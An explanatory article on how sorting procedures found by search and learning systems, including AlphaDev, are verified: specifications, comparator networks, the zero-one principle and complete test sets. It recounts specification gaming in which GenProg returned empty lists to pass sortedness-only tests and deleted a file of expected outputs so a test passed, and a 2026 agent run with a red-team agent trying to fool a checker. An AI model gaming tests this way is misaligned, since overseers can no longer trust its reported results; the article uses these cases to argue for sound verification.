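# Verifying sorting procedures discovered by machines

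## What a correct sort is, and how machines came to find new ones

Sorting means putting a list of items in order, such as numbers from smallest to largest or names from A to Z. The standard libraries of programming languages usually include a routine for it, and people designed nearly all of those routines. Since about 1990, search programs and learning systems have also produced sorting procedures, some with steps that the systems' designers did not foresee. In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that code from its learning system AlphaDev had gone into a widely used C++ library.

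People can check these procedures completely, which is unusual for something a machine has learned. An image classifier can do well on a million test pictures and fail on the next one, whereas a short sorting program can be verified for every possible input, even by someone who doesn't know how it was found.

### The specification

A complete check needs an exact statement of what the procedure must do, its specification. For sorting there are two conditions: the output must be in order, and it must contain the same elements as the input, each as often as in the input. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, write this as a formula. Let r₁, …, rₙ be the values that go in and o₁, …, oₙ the values that come out. The program is correct if, for every input,

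- oᵢ ≤ oᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1, and
- for every value x, the number of positions i with oᵢ = x equals the number of positions i with rᵢ = x.

Neither condition is enough alone. A program that does nothing keeps all the elements but leaves them out of order. A program that writes 0 into every position produces an ordered list of zeros. Each value must also appear as many times in the output as in the input. If the input is 2, 1, 2 and the output is 1, 1, 2, the output is in order and has the same distinct values as the input, but an extra 1 has replaced one of the 2s.

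The same-elements condition is easy to forget because no human programmer trying to sort a list would throw the list away. An automatic search might, unless its score penalises doing so. GenProg, a system first published in 2009, repairs faulty programs by simulated evolution. It makes altered copies of the program, runs each on a suite of tests, and breeds further copies from those that pass the most. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a buggy sorting program, using tests that measured whether the numbers in the output were in sorted order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which got a perfect score because an empty list has no two elements out of order.

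Weimer (2013), a co-developer of GenProg, tells the same story first-hand in a few lines on a keynote slide in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. The slide includes neither the program nor the test inputs, so this is an anecdote rather than a documented experiment. The missing details matter little, because an empty list passes any test that checks only whether the output is in order. Weimer's remedy was that more tests yield a better repair, but more tests would have helped here only if they checked that the output had the same elements as the input.

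In another case on Weimer's slides, the test compared the program's output with the correct output, which was stored in a file. This comparison checks both conditions at once, but GenProg produced a program that deleted the file and output nothing, and the test passed it. So the specification has to be complete, and the checker has to be out of the program's reach. The short sorting programs described below meet the second requirement automatically, because they have no instruction that could delete a file. It has been harder to meet in program repair generally. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the repairs reported for GenProg and two similar systems. Because of errors in the evaluation machinery, most of those repairs did not give correct outputs even on the tests they had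 supposedly passed.

### Comparators and kernels, with three elements

The simplest building block of a sorting procedure is the comparator, an operation on two positions that puts the smaller value in the first and the larger in the second. A comparator network is a sequence of comparators that is the same whatever the data. If it sorts every input of the length it is built for, it is a sorting network.

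Three comparators are enough to sort three elements. Take the list 9, 8, 7. A comparator on positions 1 and 2 gives 8, 9, 7. The next, on positions 1 and 3, gives 7, 9, 8. The last, on positions 2 and 3, gives 7, 8, 9. The same three comparators, in the same sequence, sort any other list of three. A comparator either leaves two values where they are or swaps them, so a comparator network can never lose or duplicate an element. It therefore always meets the same-elements condition, and only the order of its output needs to be checked.

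Ordinary processors have no single comparator instruction, so a programmer has to build one. One way uses conditional moves, instructions that copy a value only if the last comparison came out a certain way. Four instructions then make a comparator. They copy the first value into a spare register (a storage slot inside the processor), compare the two values and, if the second is smaller, copy it over the first and copy the saved value over the second. Such code is fast largely because it has no branches, which are points where the processor must predict which instruction comes next. Another way uses instructions that directly take the minimum or maximum of two values. A program that only takes minima and maxima is called a min-max program, and every comparator network is one.

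A sorting kernel is a short program that sorts a small, fixed number of elements. Larger sorting routines split a long list into pieces and call the kernel on the smallest ones. The obvious way to write a kernel is to translate each comparator in a sorting network into instructions. For three elements, that takes 12 instructions, four for each of the three comparators, not counting those that load and store the values. Ullrich and Hack give an 11-instruction kernel that their search program found. Here is what it does to the list 9, 8, 7.

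| Step | Instruction | First | Second | Third | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | start | 9 | 8 | 7 | – |
| 1 | copy first to spare | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | compare third with spare (less) | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | if less, copy third to spare | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | if less, copy first to third | 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | compare second with third (less) | 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 6 | copy second to first | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
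| 7 | if greater, copy third to second | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 8 | if greater, copy first to third | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 9 | compare first with spare (greater) | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | if less, copy spare to second | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 11 | if greater, copy spare to first | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

The first eight instructions do the same work as two comparators but leave the results in unexpected places. The last three do not form a comparator. They avoid a copy because the first register still holds the original middle input from step 6, which the program compares with the smallest value so far. Few people would write this by hand or be able to tell by looking at it that it is correct.

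Halfway through, the three main registers hold 8, 8 and 9, and the 7 is only in the spare. One badly placed copy would have erased it. A kernel built from copies therefore does not automatically meet the same-elements condition, so a check must cover both conditions. Ullrich and Hack's search program abandons any partial program that has erased one of the values, since no later instruction can bring it back.

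### Some inputs, enough inputs, or a proof

The table is a test on one input. People usually test software this way, by running it on a sample of inputs, comparing the results with the right answers, and hoping that it also works on the rest. This is less reliable for code that a search produced, because the search kept whatever passed the sample. Ullrich and Hack ran into this problem with four elements. They used a constraint solver (a general program for finding values that satisfy a set of conditions) to look for a kernel that sorted all 24 arrangements of four numbers, and it found none. When they required only a subset of the arrangements, it found a program in 23 minutes. That program was not guaranteed to sort the remaining arrangements, and every solution that the solver produced before its time ran out was wrong.

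The same problem arises with longer lists. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) describes Makespeare, a system that searched for fast programs with loops to sort lists of any length. Several candidates passed every training example within a strict limit on running time, but none generalised perfectly to large test lists of up to 100,001 elements under the same limit. The author found a program worth selecting only with a looser limit.

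Three 32-bit integers can take 2⁹⁶ combinations of values, about 8 × 10²⁸, and testing them all at a billion a second would take some 2.5 trillion years. But the kernel in the table contains no constants and only compares and copies values, so its steps depend only on the order pattern of the inputs, meaning their relative order, ties included. It would go through the same steps on 300, 20, 1 as on 9, 8, 7. Three numbers have 13 order patterns: six in which all three differ, six in which exactly two are equal, and one in which all are equal.

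A finite test can show that a program is correct on infinitely many inputs, or on too many to check, if the test set is complete. A complete test set is a finite set of inputs such that any program of a given class that passes on all of them is correct on every input. Someone has to prove that the set is complete for that class. A program outside the class, such as one that treats the number 1,000 specially, can pass the whole set and still be wrong.

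It is also possible to prove a program correct from its text, without running any tests. An equivalence check is a proof that two programs give the same output on every allowed input. If one is a sorting network already known to be correct, the other is correct too. The usual tool is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over, for example, 32-bit integers has a solution, and gives one if it does. The user asks the solver for an input on which the two programs differ. Any input it finds is a counterexample, and if it establishes that none exists, the programs are equivalent. Because solvers are large programs and may have bugs, some also write out a certificate, a record of the computation that a simpler, independent program can check.

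### From evolved networks to AlphaDev

The best-known early case of machine discovery in sorting dates from 1990, when the computer designer W. Daniel Hillis evolved comparator networks for 16 inputs. He had a population of networks compete alongside a population of test lists, which scored well when networks failed to sort them. The tests grew harder as the networks improved, which kept the search from settling on networks that handled only easy lists. His best network had 61 comparators, one more than the best human design at the time. The result showed that an evolutionary search could come close to the results of decades of human effort on a problem with an exact standard of correctness.

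Later evolutionary work went beyond networks to whole programs. *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) describes runs that began with random programs and continued until one could sort a list of integers. One of its measures used the absolute difference between the value at each position in the output and the value that belonged there. Only a perfectly sorted list has distance zero, so the measure covers both conditions of the specification, and an empty or constant output would gain nothing. However, each test list contained the numbers from 1 to its length exactly once, so the programs were never tested on lists with equal elements.

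By 2010, White and colleagues had used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own trials, to derive a sorting algorithm in a small language made for the purpose. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature*, presented AlphaDev, the system that drew wide attention. AlphaDev treats writing a program as a single-player game. The game starts with an empty program, and each move appends one processor instruction, such as a copy, a comparison or a conditional move. After each move, the system runs the program so far on a set of test lists (for three elements, all the sequences the team considered necessary) and compares the results with the sorted lists. The reward depends on both correctness and speed. The player wins by finishing a correct and fast program within a limited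 number of moves, and one wrong instruction can spoil all the earlier ones.

AlphaDev played the game using a version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that had mastered chess and Go. A neural network takes in the program so far and the contents of memory and registers, then estimates which instructions look promising and how good the outcome is likely to be. A tree search uses these estimates to explore continuations, and its results then train the network further.

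To favour faster kernels without branches, Mankowitz and colleagues could penalise length, because shorter programs are faster in that setting. Across kernels for three to seven elements, they found correlations between length and running time of 0.98 or higher. Programs that accept lists of varying length need branches, and for those handling up to five elements the correlation was −0.68. Longer programs tended to be faster, so the team measured running time on actual machines instead.

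The human benchmarks for the fixed lengths were sorting networks written with conditional moves. The networks for three, four and five elements have 3, 5 and 9 comparators. With four instructions per comparator, plus one load and one store per element, they take 18, 28 and 46 instructions. AlphaDev's programs took 17, 28 and 42. The one-instruction saving for three elements came from a shortcut that the team named the swap move. The team also claimed that no program for three elements could be shorter than 17 instructions, but *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) disputes this.

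The programs for lists of varying length differed more from human-written ones. The human version for up to four elements checks the list's length and calls a separate sorting network for each case. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three elements whenever there are at least three. If there is a fourth, it then runs a simplified routine that assumes the first three are already in order. When the team rewarded shorter programs, AlphaDev's version had 37 instructions, compared with 66 in the human version.

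The team worked out by hand what the machine code for sorting three, four and five elements did, rewrote it in C++, and submitted the result to libc++, the standard C++ library of the LLVM compiler project. For five elements, they chose a 43-instruction program over a 42-instruction one because it translated into better C++. The maintainers accepted the change. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, call it the first change to this part of the library in over a decade, and report speed gains of up to 70% for short sequences and about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000 elements.

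Those percentages compare the new code with what libc++ had before, not with the 18-instruction network. On one Intel processor, the time to sort three integers fell by 55%, but removing one instruction from eighteen shortens the program by less than 6%. The paper attributes the gain to both the absence of branches and the swap move. Most of it must surely come from the absence of branches, and a programmer could probably have achieved that much without a learning system by putting the known networks into the library in branchless form. For floating-point numbers on the same processor, however, the longest lists took about 1% more time to sort than before.

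Finding such kernels also turned out not to require a neural network. Mankowitz and colleagues had themselves tried a random search in its place. It failed when it started from nothing, but matched AlphaDev's lengths for three, four and five elements when it started from a correct, nearly optimal program. Then, at a compiler conference in March 2025, Ullrich and Hack presented a search that uses some built-in knowledge of sorting but no learning. Their program keeps a list of partial programs, extends the most promising one by an instruction, runs the result on every arrangement of the numbers from 1 to n, and discards duplicates and dead ends. On a notebook computer it found a kernel for three elements in 97 milliseconds, for four in 2.4 seconds and for five in 11 minutes. AlphaDev took 6 minutes, 30 minutes and roughly 17 hours on specialised hardware. Ullrich and Hack describe the difference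 as two orders of magnitude. They took AlphaDev's times from published figures, since its code was not available to run, and their own fastest setting discards some partial programs that might have led to a shortest kernel, but the gap is so wide that neither point matters much.

People can check a kernel the same way whichever of these methods produced it. AlphaDev's neural network had to be good enough to steer a search, but it could be wrong about most of the programs it considered without harming the result. Nobody verified the network, and nobody needed to, because people check the finished program, a list of 17 instructions with no neural network inside it. That check covers only that program, so the next one the network helps to write needs its own.

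## The zero-one principle for comparator networks

The zero-one principle is the theorem that a comparator network which sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every other list. Checking Hillis's best network, which sorted 16 values with 61 comparators, therefore takes only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests, one for each list of sixteen zeros and ones. Testing every order of sixteen different values would take 16! tests, about 2.1 × 10¹³, and a computer running a million tests a second would need eight months.

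These lists are therefore a complete test set for comparator networks with 16 inputs. *Optimal-Depth Sorting Networks* (2014) states the theorem that a comparator network is a sorting network if and only if it sorts all zero-one inputs. One direction is obvious, since a sorting network sorts every input, including zeros and ones. The converse is surprising at first, because a list of zeros and ones has only two different values, yet sorting all such lists guarantees that the network can also sort sixteen different numbers or names. The proof is short and shows which property of comparators the principle depends on.

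### Why zeros and ones are enough

The notation (i,j) means the comparator on positions i and j. Researchers call the positions wires or channels because the first networks were designs for electronic circuits. jix.one's *Proving 50-Year-Old Sorting Networks Optimal* (2021) dates the earliest work on these networks to around 1954.

The proof starts with functions that never reverse an order. A function f is non-decreasing if f(a) ≤ f(b) whenever a ≤ b. Rounding down to a multiple of ten is an example. Take the numbers 23 and 48. Picking the smaller and then rounding it gives 20. Rounding both first, to 20 and 40, and then picking the smaller also gives 20. This works for any non-decreasing f and any two values:

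- f(min(a, b)) = min(f(a), f(b))
- f(max(a, b)) = max(f(a), f(b))

If a ≤ b, then min(a, b) is a, so the left side of the first line is f(a). The right side is also f(a), because f(a) ≤ f(b). If b ≤ a, the same argument works with a and b exchanged, and a similar argument proves the line for the maximum. The argument fails if f reverses the order. For example, changing the sign of every number turns the smaller of two numbers into the larger.

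A comparator takes one minimum and one maximum and leaves the other wires alone. It therefore makes no difference whether f acts on all the values just before a comparator or just after it. In a network, f can move past the first comparator, then past the second, and so on to the end. Let N(a) be the output of network N on the list a, and let f(a) be the list with f applied to each element. Then

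N(f(a)) = f(N(a)).

*The 0-1-principle* (Lang, 1997) gives the proof in this form. The equation holds only because the network applies the same comparators to f(a) as to a. A program with branches might take a different path on f(a), because f could make two different values equal.

Suppose that N fails on some list a. Then some value b in the output N(a) comes directly before a smaller one. Let f be the threshold function that turns every value below b into 0 and every other value into 1. Applying f to the output puts a 1 directly before a 0, so f(N(a)) is out of order. Because f is non-decreasing, f(N(a)) equals N(f(a)), so N also fails on f(a), a list of zeros and ones. Therefore, a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list.

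The values can come from any set in which any two items have a definite order, and ties are allowed. The proof also holds for min-max programs that are not comparator networks. Because those programs can overwrite values, a test must compare the whole output with the correctly sorted list and include inputs that are already in order. The principle fails for programs built from conditional moves, such as AlphaDev's kernels. According to *Beyond 0-1*, it also fails for hardware units that sort three values in a single stage.

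### A four-wire network with a comparator missing

The comparators (1,2), (3,4), (1,3), (2,4), (2,3) sort any four values. The first two put each pair in order. Next, (1,3) compares the two minima and leaves the smallest value on wire 1, while (2,4) compares the two maxima and leaves the largest on wire 4. The last comparator puts the two remaining values in order.

Without that last comparator, the network fails on some lists. The table shows what it does to one of them, 4, 2, 3, 1, and to the zero-one list derived from it in the proof. The output is 1, 3, 2, 4, where 3 comes before 2, so the threshold function turns 1 and 2 into 0, and 3 and 4 into 1.

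| After comparator | Original values | Zeros and ones |
|---|---|---|
| start | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| (1,2) | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| (3,4) | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| (1,3) | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| (2,4) | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| (2,3), left out | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

In every row, applying the threshold function to the middle column gives the right-hand column, so the equation N(f(a)) = f(N(a)) holds at each comparator.

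The shortened network fails on exactly four of the 16 zero-one inputs: 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010. After four comparators, wire 2 holds the smaller of the two pairs' maxima, and wire 3 holds the larger of their minima. The output is wrong when the value on wire 2 is greater than the value on wire 3. With zeros and ones, this happens only when both maxima are 1 and both minima are 0, so each pair must contain one 0 and one 1.

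When the inputs are the numbers 1 to 4, the network sorts them correctly only if 1 and 2 start in the same pair. This is true of 8 of the 24 permutations, so the network fails on the other 16. Replacing 1 and 2 with 0, and 3 and 4 with 1, turns each of those 16 into one of the four zero-one inputs that the network fails to sort, with four permutations mapping to each input.

A random permutation exposes the missing comparator with probability 2/3, while a random zero-one list does so with probability only 1/4. Zero-one lists are still useful because there are few enough to try them all.

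### The smallest complete test sets

A comparator never changes a list that is already in order, so such lists need no testing. There are n + 1 sorted zero-one lists of length n, from all zeros to all ones. Parberry notes in *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification* that this leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1 lists to test, or 11 for four wires.

A complete test must include every unsorted list of zeros and ones. On three wires these lists are 010, 100, 101 and 110, and for each one, some two-comparator network fails on that list but sorts all the others.

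| Network | The only zero-one list it fails to sort |
|---|---|
| (1,3), (1,2) | 010 |
| (2,3), (1,2) | 100 |
| (1,3), (2,3) | 101 |
| (1,2), (2,3) | 110 |

A tester who skipped the input 101 would accept the network (1,3), (2,3), which turns 3, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 3. For each unsorted zero-one list of any length, there is a comparator network that fails on that list and sorts every other zero-one list of the same length. Parberry calls these single exception sorting networks and credits Chung and Ravikumar with a recursive way of building them.

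Such networks do not have to be very deep. Their depth is the number of layers they need if comparators on separate wires work at the same time. Parberry found a construction whose depth is at most D(n − 1) + 2⌈log₂(n − 1)⌉ + 2, where D(n − 1) is the smallest depth of any sorting network with one wire fewer. For 31 wires, the construction needs at most 12 layers more than the shallowest sorting network for 30 wires.

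Lists of n different numbers make a smaller complete test set, because each of them does the work of several zero-one lists. Take 2, 4, 1, 3. Its three thresholds turn it into 0100, 0101 and 1101. If a network sorts 2, 4, 1, 3, then by the equation N(f(a)) = f(N(a)) it also sorts all three of those lists. For four wires, five permutations cover all 11 unsorted zero-one lists:

- 2, 4, 1, 3 covers 0100, 0101 and 1101.
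- 2, 3, 4, 1 covers 0010, 0110 and 1110.
- 4, 1, 2, 3 covers 1000, 1001 and 1011.
- 4, 2, 3, 1 covers 1000, 1010 and 1110.
- 4, 3, 2, 1 covers 1000, 1100 and 1110.

So any comparator network that sorts these five lists sorts every list of four values.

The computer scientist Andrew Yao found that the smallest test set of permutations for any n has C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) − 1 members, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. A smaller set cannot be enough. For each unsorted zero-one list, some network fails on that list alone, so the test set has to cover every unsorted list. There are C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) lists with exactly ⌊n/2⌋ ones, and all but one of them are unsorted. Each permutation covers only one of these lists, so at least C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) − 1 permutations are needed. Proving that this many are also sufficient requires a theorem from combinatorics about arranging all the subsets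 of a set into chains, with each subset in a chain contained in the next.

| Wires | All permutations | Unsorted zero-one lists | Smallest complete set of permutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 11 | 5 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 247 | 69 |
| 16 | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 65,519 | 12,869 |
| 31 | 8.2 × 10³³ | 2,147,483,616 | 300,540,194 |

At 31 wires, Yao's set is about a seventh the size of the zero-one set, but zero-one tests are more convenient. A program can generate them by counting in binary, without first working out which permutations belong to Yao's set, and processors can run many of them at once.

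### What random tests would miss

Suppose a network with 31 wires fails on exactly one of the 2³¹ zero-one inputs. A million random zero-one tests would have about a 0.05% chance of finding that input. Even 2³¹ random tests would miss it 37% of the time, because random choices repeat some inputs and skip others. Testing each input once takes the same number of tests and is certain to find the failure.

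The chance that random lists of distinct numbers will expose the fault depends on how many ones the bad input contains. Each list covers one zero-one list for every possible number of ones. If the bad input contains a single 1, a random list has a 1 in 31 chance of covering it, so a few hundred tests would almost certainly reveal the fault. If it contains 15 ones, the chance falls to about 1 in 300 million, and a million tests would have only about a 0.3% chance of revealing the fault.

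Most faulty networks fail on far more than one input, as the shortened four-wire network does, so a modest number of random tests catches most faults. But a search that tests candidates on a fixed sample of inputs favours those that fail only on inputs outside the sample. Hillis's evolving test lists made such faults less likely to go undetected, but only testing the complete set rules them out.

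### Why there is no known shortcut for every network

The complete set of zero-one inputs doubles in size with every added wire, and there is probably no method that can decide whether any given network sorts without running an exponential number of tests. In his 1991 paper on verification, Parberry proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a comparator network has an input that it does not sort.

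NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. When the question is whether a network fails on some input, the evidence is such an input, since anyone can run the network on it and look at the output. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A quick method for any one of them would yield a quick method for all of them, and nobody has found one. Deciding whether a network fails on some input is NP-complete, so verification, which asks the opposite question of whether it sorts every input, is co-NP-complete.

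A single short list that a network fails to sort proves the network incorrect. Nobody knows of equally short evidence that would prove every correct network correct. The zero-one principle makes it possible to prove any correct network correct by testing, but for a network with n inputs this requires 2ⁿ − n − 1 test results.

Parberry's proof turns a logical puzzle into a network. The puzzle has n variables and n clauses of three variables each, and every variable occurs exactly three times. A solution makes exactly one variable in each clause true. Parberry shows that this puzzle is NP-complete, then builds a network with 5n wires, five for each variable. Five zeros on a variable's wires stand for "false" and five ones for "true".

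The first comparators produce three copies of each variable's value, one for each place where the variable occurs, and use the two outer wires to check that all five inputs agreed. A three-wire sorting network then sorts the copies in each clause, and outputs 0, 0, 1 if exactly one of the three variables is true. The rest of the network sorts everything that reaches it except the patterns that a solution to the puzzle produces. Parberry builds this part using a network that sorts every zero-one input but one, the same kind that shows why no zero-one test can be left out. The finished network fails on some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to tell whether any given network sorts would therefore also be a fast way to solve these puzzles.

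Verifying that a comparator network sorts is co-NP-complete even when only shallow networks are considered. The depth of a network determines its running time in hardware, so engineers have reason to build only shallow ones, and these might have been easier to verify. Parberry's earlier proof covered networks of depth 2D(n) + 6⌈log₂ n⌉ plus a constant, where D(n) is the minimum depth needed to sort n inputs. His 1991 paper proves the same result for depth D(n) + 4⌈log₂ n⌉ plus a constant.

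The result does not prove that a quick method is impossible, since nobody has proved that for any NP-complete problem. It also concerns the worst case as n grows, and many actual networks are easier to verify. jix.one reports from experience that, with enough wires, most networks that come up in a search for good ones can be verified much faster than by trying all the inputs. The faster methods use SAT solvers, which decide whether a formula in true-or-false variables has a solution, and decision diagrams, which store large sets of zero-one lists compactly. For a small number of wires, according to jix.one, trying all 2ⁿ inputs is so simple that it is hard to beat.

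A network's structure can also make it easier to verify. The computer scientist Kenneth Batcher designed networks that sort two halves of the input and then merge them, and a single proof about the design covers all input lengths. A network that only merges two sorted lists needs far fewer tests than one that sorts. Networks found by search often lack such structure.

### The principle inside a search

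Search programs also use the principle on unfinished networks. The first part of a network matters only for which zero-one lists it can output, because the remaining comparators have to sort only those lists. In the four-wire network, there are 16 possible input lists. After the first two comparators only 9 different lists are possible, after four only 6, and at the end only the 5 sorted lists. *An Improved Subsumption Testing Algorithm for the Optimal-Size Sorting Network Problem* (2017) divides such output sets further by the number of ones, which no comparator can change.

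The search can use these sets to discard candidates. Let P and Q be two possible beginnings of a network, with the same number of comparators. If every zero-one list that Q can output is also a possible output of P, then any comparators that complete P to a sorting network also complete Q, because they already sort all of Q's outputs. The search can therefore drop P and keep Q. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) states this as a lemma and combines it with the zero-one principle. Proofs that a network has the minimum size rely on the same idea.

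Without the comparator between wires 2 and 3, the network in the four-wire example fails to sort four inputs. All four come out as the same list, 0101, so the missing comparator has only one unsorted list to repair. A single unsorted list late in a network may come from many different inputs.

### A search on 31 wires in October 2026

AI research agents recently used the zero-one principle both to search for a sorting network and to check the result. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which agents built on Anthropic's Claude models work on problems whose answers a program can check. In one run, Ganesan gave the agents a one-sentence goal of improving an entry for 25 to 40 inputs in a public table of the best-known sorting networks. The agents chose the entry, wrote the checking program, searched, and reported the result without further help.

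The first agent picked 31 inputs from Dobbelaere's table, *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*. The record for that size was 180 comparators, and the known lower bound was 141. The record network is a 32-wire merging design with one wire removed. The agent chose 31 because evolutionary search had improved the entries for 28 to 30 inputs but never this one.

The checking program tests a candidate on all 2³¹ zero-one inputs in about 8 to 15 seconds. It is this fast because it uses bit-slicing, which packs many tests into each machine word, one bit per test. On single bits, the minimum is logical AND and the maximum is logical OR, so with 64-bit words, one AND and one OR perform a comparator on 64 tests at once. The inputs form about 33.6 million batches of 64, so a network of 180 comparators needs about 12 billion operations, which take a modern processor a few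 seconds. Testing all 31! permutations at a billion a second would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ years.

Checking takes much longer as networks grow. At the same rate, a 40-wire network would take between one and two hours to check, and a 64-wire network would take more than two thousand years, even without counting the extra comparators.

Because an agent had written the checking program, the system tested it before the search began. The program accepted three correct networks, with 180, 181 and 186 comparators, and rejected five faulty entries, including the record network with one comparator missing. A second agent then wrote 23 files intended to get an invalid solution accepted, including the 30-wire record with an unused wire added, but the program rejected them all.

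Six search runs followed, and none found a sorting network with 179 comparators. Several evolved new networks from the record network. One of these runs kept a list of 1,024 zero-one inputs on which earlier candidates had failed, and tested each new candidate on those first. This raised the speed from about 52,000 candidates a second on each processor core to about 300,000. One failure is enough to reject a network, but a candidate that passes this pretest must still be tested on the complete set of inputs. Another run showed that removing any single comparator from the record network stops it from sorting correctly, but a quite different network with 179 comparators might still exist.

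The closest attempt kept the first 60 comparators fixed. After these, the 2³¹ zero-one inputs produce only 28,024 different unsorted lists. The agent varied the other 119 comparators to sort as many of those lists as possible, and only one remained unsorted. Ganesan describes this as a near miss and does not count it as a result. The remaining list may come from many original inputs, since on average about 77,000 inputs lead to each possible list after the first 60 comparators. A random sample might well have exposed this network's failure, whereas the odds calculated above apply to a network that fails on only one original input.

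The system returned the network it had started from. Another agent, which had seen only the problem statement and the network, wrote its own checker in C and confirmed that the 180 comparators sort all 2³¹ zero-one inputs. The final report claimed only a tie with the record. Ganesan has not yet published the files from the run, but the network is in the public table, so anyone can repeat the test. The run took 2 hours and 38 minutes and cost $7.59 in model usage.

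All these checks missed a mistake in the scoring. The system was supposed to give smaller networks higher scores, but the agent that set up the task had entered the range backwards. The 186-comparator network scored 1.0, the record scored about 0.45, and a network with 179 comparators would have scored 0.36. The zero-one test correctly determined whether each network sorted, but it doesn't check whether the score rewards the networks that people want. Because the system reports the highest-scoring solution, Ganesan notes that a valid network with 179 comparators would have stayed in the archive unnoticed.

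## Exhaustive testing of short machine-code programs

Kernels built from conditional moves, such as AlphaDev's, need a larger test set than the zero-one lists. One complete set has 13 lists for three elements and 545,835 for eight, and a computer can run a finished kernel on all of them in under a second. A kernel that passes is correct on every list of 32-bit integers, even though eight such integers can take 2²⁵⁶ combinations of values, or about 10⁷⁷.

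### Why one list for each order pattern is enough

The argument applies to programs that only compare and copy their inputs, using copy, comparison and conditional move instructions. These programs contain no constants. They never use a register before it holds one of the inputs, and they make a comparison before their first conditional move.

Two lists have the same order pattern if the values at every pair of positions compare the same way in both lists, as in (300, 20, 300) and (2, 1, 2).

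The lemma states that if a compare-and-copy program sorts one list correctly, it also correctly sorts every other list with the same order pattern.

The proof compares two runs of the program, one instruction at a time, on lists a and b with the same pattern. At every point, each register holds the value from the same input position in both runs. If a register holds a₂ in the first run, for instance, it holds b₂ in the second. This is true at the start, when position i holds aᵢ in one run and bᵢ in the other, and copying a value keeps it true. Where the first run compares aᵢ with aⱼ, the second compares bᵢ with bⱼ, and the result is the same because the lists have the same pattern. A conditional move therefore copies in both runs or in neither, which also keeps the statement true.

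At the end, the value in each output position came from the same input position in both runs. If the output for a is in order, so is the output for b, because any two input positions compare the same way in a and b. If the output for a contains each value as often as a does, the same holds for b, because two positions hold equal values in b exactly when they do in a. So the program sorts b correctly whenever it sorts a correctly.

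A tester can therefore pick any one list for each order pattern, and the numbers from 1 to n are enough to write all the patterns of n elements. The proof also works for programs with branches, which the zero-one principle does not cover, because each comparison has the same result in both runs and so the program jumps to the same place.

Testing every order pattern is not enough to prove a program correct if the program does arithmetic on the numbers it sorts. The documentation for the sorting library djbsort (2026) includes portable code that finds the smaller of two numbers by subtracting one from the other and using the sign of the result, with a correction for differences too large to fit in a register. A 32-bit version without the correction would pass a test on every order pattern of the numbers from 1 to 8. But subtracting 2,000,000,000 from −2,000,000,000 gives −4,000,000,000, which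 does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer. The result would wrap round to the positive number 294,967,296, and the program would leave the larger number first. The tools that come with djbsort translate the machine code back into minima and maxima, and then check the resulting min-max program.

AlphaDev's fixed-length kernels meet the conditions of the lemma. One of the rules Mankowitz and colleagues set for the search forbids a program from reading a register before writing to it.

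### The number of tests

Each order pattern of n elements is a way to split the positions into groups that hold equal values and put the groups in order. Four elements can form one group in 1 way, two groups in 7 ways, three in 6 and four in 1. Two groups have 2 possible orders, three have 6 and four have 24, so the total is 1 + 7 × 2 + 6 × 6 + 24 = 75 patterns. The totals for each n are the ordered Bell numbers.

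In their supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues compare four candidate test sets. The table gives their counts next to the number of possible inputs.

| Elements | Lists of 32-bit integers | Zero-one lists | Permutations | Order patterns | Lists of numbers from 1 to n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 7 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| 4 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 15 | 24 | 75 | 256 |
| 5 | 1 × 10⁴⁸ | 31 | 120 | 541 | 3,125 |
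| 6 | 6 × 10⁵⁷ | 63 | 720 | 4,683 | 46,656 |
| 7 | 3 × 10⁶⁷ | 127 | 5,040 | 47,293 | 823,543 |
| 8 | 1 × 10⁷⁷ | 255 | 40,320 | 545,835 | 16,777,216 |

The zero-one column shows 2ⁿ − 1 rather than 2ⁿ because all zeros and all ones have the same order pattern. Lists that are already in order must stay in the test set, since a program built from copies can corrupt them. The lists counted in the last column include every order pattern, most of them several times. For example, 1, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 3 and 2, 2, 3 have the same pattern.

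Even the largest of these test sets is quick to run on a single finished kernel. An eight-element kernel has about 90 instructions, so running it on all 545,835 patterns takes about 50 million instructions. A search, however, has to test every program it considers. By Ullrich and Hack's count, AlphaDev went through about six million programs for five elements. Testing that many on 541 patterns each takes about 3 billion runs, and on 545,835 patterns it would take about 3 trillion. Mankowitz and colleagues found that the tests slowed training considerably at six elements, and they considered larger sizes intractable.

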